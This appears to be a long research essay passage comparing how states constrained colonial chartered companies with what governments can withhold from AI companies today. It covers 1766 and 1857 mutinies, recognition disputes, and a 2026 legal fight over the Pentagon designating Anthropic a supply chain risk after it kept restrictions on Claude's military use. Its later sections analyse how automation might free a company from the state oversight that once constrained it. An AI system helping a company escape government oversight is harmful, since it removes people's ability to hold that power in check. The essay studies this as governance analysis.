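The Company yielded here because its charter let the minister object to its dealings with foreign powers, and because refusing would have left it to face Portugal, and perhaps Britain, alone. A lack of soldiers was not the reason, since it had just won the only battle. More soldiers might have made Rhodes more willing to risk refusing, but his shareholders and supplies would still have been under British control.

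### Did recognition only ratify power?

In 1928 an arbitrator had to decide how much a company's rule had counted in international law. The United States and the Netherlands both claimed Palmas, a small inhabited island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. The United States had acquired the Philippines from Spain in 1898 and argued that Spain had discovered Palmas. The Netherlands relied on agreements that the Dutch East India Company (VOC) had made with local princes from 1677 onward, and on the authority that Dutch officials had exercised there since then.

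The arbitrator, the Swiss jurist Max Huber, awarded the island to the Netherlands. He held that discovery alone gave at most an incomplete title, which could not prevail over another state's continuous and peaceful exercise of authority. The Dutch had not protested when they learned of the treaty between Spain and the United States, but he held that this did not matter. The ruling supports the view that exercising authority over a territory counts for more than having a claim to it on paper.

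But Huber credited that power to the Dutch state. He reasoned that states had given chartered companies public powers to acquire and govern colonies, so the VOC's acts were legally acts of the Netherlands. On this reasoning, a chartered company strengthened its home state's title by governing better. Ten years earlier, Lord Sumner had similarly held that the British South Africa Company had conquered Southern Rhodesia for the Crown. Huber also held that the VOC's agreements with the princes were not treaties between equals, though they could be evidence of Dutch authority.

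Recognition therefore did more than ratify the power a private ruler already had. Leopold won recognition for land he did not control, and the British South Africa Company lost land after winning a battle. It is much harder to refute the view that recognition merely ratified the power of the states that granted it. They recognized Leopold because he was useful in their rivalry with one another, and Portugal accepted his claim to the coast because stronger countries insisted.

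Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, finds that European states never conquered territory from each other's formally established colonies between 1815 and 1914, although they regularly took land from each other within Europe. He attributes this to rules shared by governments that considered one another civilized. They did not apply these rules to Africans and Asians, whose lands they took by force.

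Goettlich tests this on the two crises that came closest to war. In one, a small French expedition reached Fashoda on the upper Nile in 1898, before a much stronger British and Egyptian force arrived. The French hoped that a flag and a few officers would support a legal claim, and did not expect to win a battle. France eventually withdrew because Britain was stronger and refused to negotiate until the French left. Goettlich still counts the case as support, because both governments argued at length that they had not violated the other's territory. A skeptic could reply that governments offer legal arguments for whatever they already intend to do.

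Peace in Europe between colonial rivals could also explain the pattern, and Goettlich concedes that it was probably necessary. Recognition also did not protect everyone who had it. Britain recognized the independence of the Orange Free State, a Boer republic, in 1854 and annexed it in 1900.

Recognition by other states saved the colonial powers a good deal of labor, because a government did not need a large army to guard a border its neighbors respected. When war broke out in 1914, the two main ports of German East Africa had no coastal defenses, in keeping with the principles agreed at Berlin in 1885. A company with cheap automated defenses would gain less from this kind of protection than Leopold did in 1885, when he had a flag, a few stations and almost no army.

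## Did these dependences bind companies as tightly as labor did?

A company that lost a charter or a treaty usually had months or years to respond, but a company whose soldiers refused orders might have only days. Labor was the tighter constraint by that measure. But the companies defeated most open revolts in their own ranks, usually by turning one group of soldiers against another, whereas they nearly always made concessions when a strong state withdrew its permission.

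### An army of hired men

In a 1769 speech, Robert Clive called the East India Company sovereign and said it had twenty million subjects and an army of fifty thousand men, according to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*. If his round numbers are right, the Company had one soldier for every 400 subjects. By 1857 the Company employed about 45,000 British soldiers and more than 230,000 Indian ones, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Sepoy Mutiny*.

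The Indian infantrymen, called sepoys, joined because the Company paid better than other employers and because service could raise their standing at home. The Company took the risk of relying on them because it had trouble recruiting in Britain and could not easily attract experienced men from the regular army.

### The officers' protest of 1766

The Company's officers in Bengal were British, and in 1766 nearly 200 of them tried to resign on the same day. The quarrel was over batta, an allowance for soldiers serving away from their base. After the battle of Plassey, the nawab Mir Jafar had paid them double batta. When the cost passed to the Company, the directors repeatedly ordered the governor in Calcutta to stop the extra payment, but the officers' protests kept successive governors from doing so.

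Clive finally ended the allowance known as double batta for most of the army on 1 January 1766. Officers of all three brigades secretly agreed to resign, and each signed a £500 bond that he would forfeit if he took his commission back before the allowance was restored. Malcolm reports in *The Life of Robert, Lord Clive* that civilians in Calcutta were said to have promised another 140,000 rupees. The officers had some reason for confidence because 50,000 to 60,000 Maratha troops were advancing toward the frontier.

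Clive heard of the plan on 28 April. He wrote to Madras for replacement officers and asked the private merchants of Calcutta to take commissions, but only two agreed. On 13 May the European soldiers at Monghyr took up their weapons to follow their officers, and a battalion of sepoys stopped them. Another sepoy battalion marched 104 miles in 54 hours to help the commander at Allahabad, who could not trust his European troops. Clive ordered double pay for the Indian troops for two months. By the time he reached the third brigade's station on 20 May, the protest was collapsing.

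Madras did not receive Clive's letter until 28 May, according to FIBIS's *The Batta Mutiny of 1766*, so the 65 officers it released came too late to affect the outcome. Clive still needed officers, and he took back most of the men who had resigned, provided they signed up for three years and agreed to give a year's notice before leaving. One captain had gone over to a neighboring ruler, who handed him back. The Company sent him to England but later reinstated him, and he ended his career as a lieutenant-general.

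Clive never restored the allowance, but he had authorized Colonel Smith, whose brigade faced the Marathas, to make terms with the officers in an extreme emergency. Clive evidently thought a Maratha attack might force him to give in. He also won only because the sepoys obeyed him, since if they had joined the officers, he would have had almost nobody to send against them.

### 1857 and 1859

In 1857 the Company's sepoys refused orders. The Bengal Army, the largest of the Company's three armies, then had 135,000 Indian soldiers and 24,000 Europeans, according to the National Army Museum's *Why did the Indian Mutiny happen?* The Company had cut the number of British regiments in India after 1849, partly to save money.

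The first refusals were peaceful. Cambridge University Press' *A madness ate into all the army* (2025) compares them to Gandhi's later non-cooperation campaigns. In late April, 85 cavalrymen at Meerut refused to perform a firing drill because they believed the new cartridges were greased with pig and cow fat. A court martial sent them to prison. On 10 May their comrades broke them out and killed the Europeans they found, and the next day the mutineers took Delhi. The revolt spread to all ten of the Bengal Army's light cavalry regiments and most of its 74 Indian infantry regiments. Many of the men went home without ever fighting the British, but the Company still lost their labor.

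Reinforcements from Britain took months to arrive. In the meantime the Company relied on its Madras and Bombay armies, which mostly stayed loyal, and on Sikhs, Punjabi Muslims and Gurkhas. According to the National Army Museum, these men had little in common with the high-caste Hindus of the Bengal Army and feared a return to Mughal rule.

The British won the war, but on 1 November 1858 Lord Canning, the governor-general, read out the Queen's proclamation transferring the government of India from the Company to the Crown. Brereton writes in *The White Mutiny* that Canning then congratulated the Company's European cavalrymen on becoming "an integral part of the Royal forces".

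Nobody had asked them, and since they had enlisted with the Company, they wanted either a new enlistment bounty or a discharge. In 1859 some of them refused to parade. Stanley's *White mutiny* treats the affair as a protest shaped by ideas about rights and experience of work that the men had brought from Britain. The government gave way and offered them discharge with free passage home. About 10,000 accepted, and fewer than 3,000 of these later joined the British Army.

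The employer in 1859 was the Crown, so the episode provides little evidence of what a company would have conceded. But it complicates the lesson of Britain's takeover of the British South Africa Company's police in 1898, because soldiers may refuse to be handed over.

### The risings of 1896–97

The Jameson Raid left the British South Africa Company with few police in its own territory. In March 1896 the Ndebele, whom the British called the Matabele, rose against it. By mid-April they controlled the countryside, and the settlers were holding out in two towns. The Shona, to the northeast, joined the rising some weeks later. The website The British Empire claims that within a week the Shona had killed every settler within 80 miles of Salisbury, the Company's capital. This is probably exaggerated, but the Company clearly had almost no warning.

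The people the Company governed stopped obeying after it had sent its own armed men away. No workforce had walked out. *Cecil Rhodes*, Oriel College's memorandum on his career, concludes that the Company's policies caused the conflict.

EBSCO's *British Subdue African Resistance in Rhodesia* notes that the Company needed imperial troops to put down the revolts. The Company paid for them. Scouting Books from Zimbabwe's *One Hundred Years On* reports that their commander, Sir Frederick Carrington, said he would need another 5,000 European soldiers to finish the campaign, and that Rhodes first met the Ndebele chiefs for peace talks on 21 August. Rhodes held no such talks with the Shona. Company and imperial forces burned Shona villages, took or destroyed their grain, and dynamited caves where men, women and children were sheltering. According to Oriel College, more than 20,000 Africans died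 in this war and the war of 1893.

### Eight withdrawals compared

The table compares these four episodes with four in which an outside party withdrew a permission. For each episode, it shows what the company lost, how soon the company yielded, and whether it found a substitute.

| Episode | What the company lost | How soon it yielded | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor: Bengal officers, 1766 | Nearly 200 officers | It did not; the protest collapsed in about three weeks | Sepoys and loyal officers, then most of the same men |
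| Labor: Bengal Army, 1857 | Most of its Indian regiments, and Delhi within a day | It did not, but the Crown replaced it within 18 months | Other Indian troops at once, British troops after months |
| Labor: European regiments, 1859 | About 10,000 men | The Crown, by then the employer, let them go within months | Partial: fewer than 3,000 re-enlisted |
| Labor: Ndebele and Shona risings, 1896–97 | Control of the countryside within weeks | It negotiated with the Ndebele after five months | Imperial troops, at the Company's expense |
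| Permission: Mughal emperor, 1689–90 | Trade at Surat and most of Bombay | It sought a pardon after about ten months | None |
| Permission: Parliament, 1698 | Its monopoly, and its own right to trade after 1701 | It agreed to merge with its rival after four years | A £315,000 share in the rival |
| Permission: Parliament, 1773 | Access to state loans without oversight | It accepted new institutions within about a year | None, though allies in Parliament softened the terms |
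| Permission: British diplomacy, 1891 | Its claim to most of Gaza | At once | None, apart from a right of passage to the coast |

A company changed course in all four permission cases, but in the labor cases only Rhodes's company did, when it opened talks with the Ndebele. If labor were simply the tighter constraint, one would expect the reverse.

However, these eight well-known episodes are not a representative sample, and two others do not fit the pattern. The East India Company ignored the Commons resolution of 1694 against its monopoly, and Rhodes ignored Lobengula's repudiation of the Rudd Concession. Companies gave way when the other party had troops nearby or controlled something they could not get elsewhere, such as the London market, but they could ignore a refusal of permission from anyone else.

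The table also understates labor's power. For years before 1766, the officers kept their double allowance against the directors' orders without having to resign or mutiny, because the governors in Calcutta gave in first. A list of revolts would omit those years. Presumably much of what a company spent on pay and pensions bought obedience in this way.

In every labor case the company, or the Crown after it, had other soldiers to call on. The East India Company could use sepoys against European officers, and Sikhs against sepoys, because the groups differed in religion, pay and grievances. No company in the table lost all its soldiers at once. If one had, it could hardly have lasted more than a few days in hostile country, whereas the East India Company traded for three years after Parliament gave its monopoly away. Labor as a whole was therefore the more urgent need, though a company could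 survive losing any one group of workers.

### Why Parliament was slower than a mutiny

The 1766 protest ended about three weeks after Clive heard of it. If he had asked London for instructions the day he heard, the reply would have arrived ten months later, at the end of February 1767, after he had resigned as governor in January.

The same delay protected governors from the directors in London. In 1732 the directors dismissed the entire council that governed Bengal, but such orders were slow to arrive. Parliament's best opportunities to intervene were even further apart, because after 1793 it renewed the Company's powers for twenty years at a time.

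Distance only partly explains this weak oversight. The British South Africa Company answered to a minister who could telegraph Cape Town, yet the government seldom used its powers under the charter. In *Crown and Charter*, Galbraith (1974) attributes this to officials seeing that taking responsibility might cost money and growing increasingly timid as they faced an aggressive Rhodes. He adds that most of the Company's directors made little effort to supervise Rhodes while he seemed to be succeeding.

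Withdrawing permission could take effect as quickly as a mutiny when the party withdrawing it had someone on the spot, as Aurangzeb did at Bombay and Britain did on the road to Beira. Charters were therefore a slow means of control partly because governments relied on sailing ships to reach companies. A government that can reach a company within the hour does not face that delay.

### How permissions and labor affected each other

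The needs for labor and permission were linked, since companies often used one to obtain the other. A royal charter of 1661 gave the East India Company the right to raise its own forces, and Parliament gave it the power to punish soldiers under military law. But the Mutiny Act for the Company's service did not mention the contract between an officer and the Company, and in 1766 one lieutenant refused to plead on that ground. The court martial convicted him anyway. Malcolm says that doubts about the law still made the judges lenient, and none of the six officers convicted of mutiny was sentenced to death.

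A permission could also require a company to hire more people. In its first years, the British South Africa Company spent about £150,000 a year on a police force because the imperial authorities required one as a safeguard against African attacks. Zim Field Guide's *The 1893 Matabeleland campaign* quotes a memoir that calls the force the Company's "most ruinous item of expenditure" in 1891, when its funds were running low.

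When a company's own soldiers failed, it could usually get enough replacements only from its home state, which then took more control. The East India Company lost India to the Crown the year after the sepoys rebelled. The British South Africa Company lost command of its police in 1898, after the Raid and the risings. In both cases Britain had long had the legal power to intervene, but it acted only after a military failure had made the company dependent on British troops. An automated force that never mutinied would have spared both companies that kind of rescue. This is a serious objection to the claim that states would keep their power over companies, since it suggests that some of that power came from the companies' need for labor.

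Legitimacy also affected how many soldiers a company needed. One soldier for every 400 people cannot force each of them to pay taxes, and many of Clive's fifty thousand were guarding the frontiers. Most people in Bengal must have obeyed for other reasons. Some probably thought the Company had a right to govern, since Indian officials still collected the taxes under a Mughal title. Others may have feared the consequences of refusing. The ratio of soldiers to subjects does not show how common each motive was.

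Warren Hastings described something similar in 1783, after Parliament and the directors had tried to remove him as governor-general. He wrote that his authority had for a time been "wholly destroyed", but that the public believed some hidden influence still supported him, and this belief worked almost as well as legal power. Hastings was defending his record, so he may have flattered himself. But by his account, people obeyed him because they believed he had backing in London, which makes outside permission one source of a ruler's authority over his subjects.

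The British South Africa Company could draw on much less of this belief. It had conquered the Ndebele only in 1893, and they rebelled within three months of its police leaving, though drought, locusts and cattle disease also contributed. The Indian rebels of 1857 had a rival source of legitimacy. Many sepoys wanted to restore Mughal rule under Bahadur Shah, the last emperor. According to the National Army Museum, dispossessed princes also attracted mutineers because people thought the princes had the authority to lead.

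If legitimacy was valuable mainly because it reduced the number of soldiers a company needed, automation would reduce its value. A company with cheap machines to guard its buildings and patrol its roads would have less to fear from its subjects' anger than Clive did. It would still want willing subjects if it needed them to work, trade or pay taxes.

The same reasoning applies to only part of the value of recognition by other states. Recognition let a company keep fewer soldiers on its borders, and cheap automated defenses would do the same. But recognition also gave a company access to things that soldiers did not provide, such as a land title that a foreign bank would accept or a port that would admit its ships. A company that automated its labor might therefore stop caring what its subjects thought of it but still care roughly as much as before about foreign governments.

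### What the record leaves out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that a state had already approved. Parliament and the Crown chose whom to charter, and they preferred men with money and connections, who had more to lose in London than an outsider would. Such companies were likely to yield to the state whether or not they had to. Hardly anyone with a real army tried to rule territory without permission, so almost no cases show how a strong company would have fared alone. Orélie-Antoine and Mayréna, who tried to become kings of Araucanía and Sedang without permission, had no army.

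Historians have also written less about the companies that failed. According to the review of *Outsourcing Empire* in Connections, the book treats the short-lived company-states haphazardly and concentrates on the English and Dutch East India Companies. Many of the others worked in the Atlantic, where Phillips and Sharman argue that companies faced stronger competition from private traders at home and were more likely to be drawn into their sponsors' wars. If so, failed permissions ruined many companies that historians seldom count, and judging by the survivors understates how important charters were.

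Records of the labor disputes have gaps too. FIBIS reports that the Bengal government's secret proceedings from 13 March to 12 August 1766 are missing, and that no official list of the officers who resigned seems to survive. It suspects the names were removed deliberately, perhaps to protect the men whom Clive took back. Malcolm admired Clive and worked from the Clive family's papers, which may have shaped the story that Clive never wavered.

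Outside permissions therefore did not bind companies as tightly as labor did. A company could rule for years after losing a particular permission, but not for a week without soldiers. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that permissions seldom decided whether a company could govern on a given day but strongly influenced which territory, revenue and property it could keep. They had this influence only when the party that gave them could send troops or close a market. For the second premise of the argument about AI companies, this means that companies did depend on states, partly because their soldiers sometimes failed them, but losing a state's support affected them more slowly than losing their soldiers.

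## What can states withhold from an AI company today?

An AI company still needs permissions from governments, even though it has no garrisons to pay. Governments register it, enforce its contracts, let it raise money, control exports of the chips it runs on, connect its data centers to the grid and allow it to sell. The East India Company got most of its permissions from one Parliament and one emperor, whereas an AI company gets them from many governments. It can sometimes go elsewhere when one refuses, but a government it has never dealt with can also deprive it of something important.

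### What governments supply

A company exists in law because a state registers it, and the state can attach terms. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A charity controlled the business, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to stop the change. In October 2025 both said they would not object, after OpenAI accepted conditions that included a safety committee with the power to halt a model's release. This was a little like bargaining over a charter, but a company can replace its registration much more easily than a charter. Tesla moved its registration from Delaware to Texas in 2024 and carried on as before. Companies can also register in Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras, but the zone itself began under a Honduran law.

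Courts decide what a company owns and which promises it can enforce. In April 2025, in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox Corp.*, the US appeals court for patent cases held that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data is not enough to get a patent. An AI company can often keep such work secret instead, but lawsuits against it are a bigger threat. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites.

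Governments can also restrict who invests in which companies. Since January 2025 the United States has barred Americans from some investments in Chinese firms that develop AI. American firms can still raise money in the world's largest capital market. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in a listing, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul (*Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*).

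Chips are harder to replace than investors. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and the United States restricts who may buy chips designed by American firms. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia, the leading designer, that it would need a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier restrictions. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licenses. Chinese AI companies had no say in either decision, although they could buy some chips from Huawei, a Chinese maker. A company that loses its supply of new chips can keep using the ones it has, so the loss would probably affect it gradually, over months or years.

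A grid operator can cut off electricity much faster. A Texas law of June 2025 requires very large new customers, including data centers, to be ready to lose grid power in an emergency. A company can generate its own electricity, but then it needs other permissions. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, ran gas turbines at its Memphis data center, and in July 2025 the county health department granted it an air permit for 15 of them.

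Finally, states can withhold permission to sell. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, because it was not satisfied with DeepSeek's answers about personal data. The European Commission gained a broader power on 2 August 2026, when it could begin to enforce the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can ask a company to restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a company that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

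An AI company could leave the European market and keep selling elsewhere. That would be expensive, but the company would survive. The East India Company did not have this option, because it had no substitute for London. An AI company is more vulnerable to the country where it has its staff, investors and most of its computers.

### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

In 2026 the U.S. government tried to cut off Anthropic, an American AI company. The company's dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began over a contract clause. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the history, most of which neither side contests.

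American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use for military customers were looser than those for the public. They permitted uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But they had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

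In the fall of 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the Department switch suppliers.

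On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier from certain work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

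Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Several agencies shut off Claude within hours. The formal designations, under two statutes, followed on 3 March.

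Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic went much further than canceling a contract. Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing, and both also sell to the military. Taken literally, the order would have cut Anthropic off from those suppliers as well as from its customers. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorized this part of the order.

### Two statutes and two courts

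Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. An excluded company has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, under one of the statutes, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged the designation under the other statute, along with the orders of 27 February, in a federal district court in California.

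Section 3252, the statute at issue in California, comes from a 2010 defense bill, written when Congress was worried about attacks on military computer systems. It applies when "an adversary" might sabotage such a system, plant harmful functions in it or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 of the 2018 Act applies when "any person" might do such things, and its list of acts ends with "or otherwise manipulate".

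Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. She held that Section 3252 covers hidden sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The government's case for the designation rested almost entirely on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. He had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. But Anthropic could not access or alter Claude once the Department had installed it, and the government stopped relying on his warning.

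Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. In his memorandum, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after the memorandum's date, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here". Lin made her earlier temporary injunction permanent and refused to pause it even briefly, according to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). She left the Department free to buy its AI from another company.

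The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, and that Anthropic had done so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a defense system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. The majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

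The two courts could disagree about supply chain risk because of this difference in wording. The National Law Review reports that Katsas thought Lin had reasonably concluded that Anthropic meant no harm, but the 2018 Act did not require harmful intent. Lin also stressed that Anthropic could do nothing to a model after delivery, whereas Katsas was concerned with what it could train into one beforehand. The Department reduces that risk by testing each new model before using it, but tests may miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual circumstances.

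Both courts were judging the same events when they disagreed about free speech, so the wording of the statutes does not explain that disagreement. The majority found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term it considered essential. The Department had tolerated Amodei's writing about AI safety for years, which supports this reading. But it had also tolerated the two restrictions until the fall of 2025, and Michael's memorandum is hard to reconcile with the finding that Anthropic's statements played no part. Anthropic would probably have lost the contract even if it had kept quiet, but it is less clear that the government would have told every military contractor to shun it.

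The majority held that a chance to object afterward satisfied due process because the government had to act quickly. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority noted that the war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it covers only subversive or deceptive acts. Under a broader reading, she warned, any contractor who refuses the Secretary's terms risks being legally treated as a national security threat. The National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying, which the government could also call a supply chain risk under the majority's reading.

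### What the exclusion cost

Anthropic told the California court that if the full measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected with the Department. It estimated the loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted it to ask how the measures would affect them. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defense agency.

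The D.C. Circuit saw less danger. In April it refused to suspend the designation and described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. In September it noted reports that investors valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion. Two months later the company raised about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement in a stock listing.

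Lin suspended the full measures on 26 March, less than a month after the government announced them, and her orders have protected Anthropic ever since. Investors were valuing a company that could still sell to almost everyone except the Department, so Anthropic's success with them does not show that the full measures would have been harmless.

The exclusion under the 2018 Act remains in force. Contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Department but may use it for other customers. The boundary is unclear because the rule covers anything a contractor uses "as part of the performance" of a contract, which might include its accounting software. The National Law Review expects some contractors to stop using Anthropic's products entirely to be safe.

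On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or the full court, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such petitions usually fail, but two days later Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

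The American government closed a market to Anthropic within hours, faster than Parliament ever closed one to the East India Company. Anthropic has still not given in. It could hold out because it had other customers and because a judge stopped the government from driving them away, so it relied for protection on the same state that had excluded it.

That defense depended on Anthropic being an American company. Lin observed that many targets of Section 3252 are foreign actors with no constitutional right to due process, and she contrasted them with Anthropic, a domestic company that does a large business with the federal government. A company that declared itself independent of the United States would weaken its claim to that protection. Indian rulers had a similar problem in the nineteenth century, when British judges declined to hear their disputes with the East India Company because they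 considered them matters between sovereigns.

### Governments that depend on companies

The dispute also showed how much the government relied on Claude. The Department barred its contractors from using the model but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, and Anthropic raised this contradiction in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. The California ruling cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Department, began using it around that time.

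Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day he cut Anthropic off. So the Pentagon had a substitute, but needed months to switch. The delay gave Anthropic some bargaining power, but not enough to keep the contract on its own terms.

Governments have fewer substitutes for cloud computing, the rented servers that run much of their software. Britain's competition regulator found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30 to 40 percent of British customers' spending on cloud services. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centers in Virginia disrupted websites around the world, including the British tax authority's.

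A cloud company can also cut off a government deliberately. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some services to a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. According to the newspaper, the unit moved the data elsewhere within days of the first report, and the newspaper's sources said the unit planned to use Amazon instead. A state with money and a few weeks' warning can apparently replace one large provider with another, but it would be in much more trouble if all of them refused together.

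The most famous case of a government depending on a private network is Ukraine's use of Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by Musk's company SpaceX. Ukraine's army has relied on it since shortly after Russia's invasion in 2022. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk (2023) said that in 2022 Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that the service had never been active there and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to turn it on, and Isaacson accepted the correction.

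In July 2025 Reuters reported a different allegation, citing people familiar with the order: that Musk had cut coverage in parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a counteroffensive in the fall of 2022. SpaceX disputed the report. If the report is right, Musk took away a service that Ukrainian soldiers were already using in battle. Even by his own account of the Crimean episode, he decided whether another country's attack could go ahead as planned.

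Musk said in 2023 that he would have turned on coverage near Crimea if the American president had ordered him to. His power over Ukraine may therefore have depended on Washington not using its power over him. That year the Pentagon began paying for Starlink in Ukraine under a contract, which gave it a more formal say in the service.

### Are states absorbing these companies?

Singh and Reuel propose a framework in which states and AI companies can strengthen or weaken each other. Until the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Department strengthened each other. The Department's money and security clearance helped Anthropic win other government work, and the Department got a model that Hegseth said had "exquisite capabilities". After the break, both were somewhat worse off, since Anthropic lost military customers and the Department had to replace a product it liked. The framework is helpful because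 it allows for both sides to gain or lose together, but we can't use it to predict which side would give in if the relationship broke down.

Taggart and Schindler argue that technology firms are being drawn into state strategy. The cases above provide a good deal of evidence for this. The United States uses Nvidia's chips as a tool against China, and it wanted terms that would let it put Claude to any lawful military use. It can also reach foreigners through American firms. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court.

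Anthropic and Microsoft both refused to let a military use their products in certain ways, which fits this view less well. Microsoft seems to have lost little by refusing, because the customer was a foreign ministry with no power over Microsoft's business at home. Anthropic refused its own government and lost its place in the largest military market in the world. Unless a company controlled its home government from within, it could expect to lose much more by defying that government than by defying any other.

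## How have unrecognized states and privately run territories fared?

Taiwan is one of the richest places in Asia and Somaliland one of the poorest in the world, although hardly any state recognizes either, so recognition alone does not determine how well a territory does. Taiwan and Northern Cyprus have managed without it largely because a powerful state chose to provide each with much of what recognition normally brings. Private developers who wanted territory of their own have achieved much less. The one that got furthest, Próspera in Honduras, now relies on a trade agreement among seven states to recover its money.

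### Northern Cyprus and its export certificates

Turkish troops occupied the northern third of Cyprus in 1974, and in 1983 Turkish Cypriot leaders declared it an independent republic. Only Turkey recognizes it. Its farmers still sold citrus fruit and potatoes to Britain for another decade at the reduced tariffs that the European Community had agreed with Cyprus in 1972. To qualify, a shipment needed a certificate of origin, and plants also needed a certificate that they were free of pests. British officials accepted certificates issued by the authorities in the north.

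Growers and exporters from the Greek Cypriot south, led by the firm S. P. Anastasiou (Pissouri), challenged this in an English court, which referred the case to the European Court of Justice. The British government and the European Commission argued that accepting a certificate did not mean recognizing whoever had stamped it, and that the 1972 agreement was supposed to benefit everyone on the island. In July 1994 the European court ruled against them. It reasoned that the system works only if the importing country can check a doubtful certificate with the office that issued it. Member states could not do that with officials of a government they did not recognize, so they could accept certificates only from the Republic of Cyprus.

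Under the ruling, goods from the north could still enter without a certificate of origin if the importer paid the full duty. The duty hurt the north's clothing makers, and many of their factories closed. Fruit and potatoes could not enter without a valid health certificate. Turkey replaced Britain as the north's largest customer.

Exporters then tried to rely on Turkey's standing instead of their own. They sent citrus to a Turkish port, where Turkish inspectors issued the health certificate, and shipped it on to Britain. The court allowed this in principle in 2000. In 2003 it ruled that citrus also needed a mark of origin that only officials in the country of origin could check, which blocked this route again.

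A private body has provided a partial solution since 2004, when Cyprus joined the European Union. The Turkish Cypriot Chamber of Commerce issues papers that let northern goods cross into the south free of duty. The European Commission authorized the chamber to do this with the agreement of the Republic of Cyprus, whose authority the north rejects. A company that governed territory could presumably issue such papers too, but it would need the same kind of consent.

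Turkey also funds much of the north's budget and keeps tens of thousands of troops there. Without that help, losing the British market might have done far more damage.

### What Taiwan uses instead of recognition

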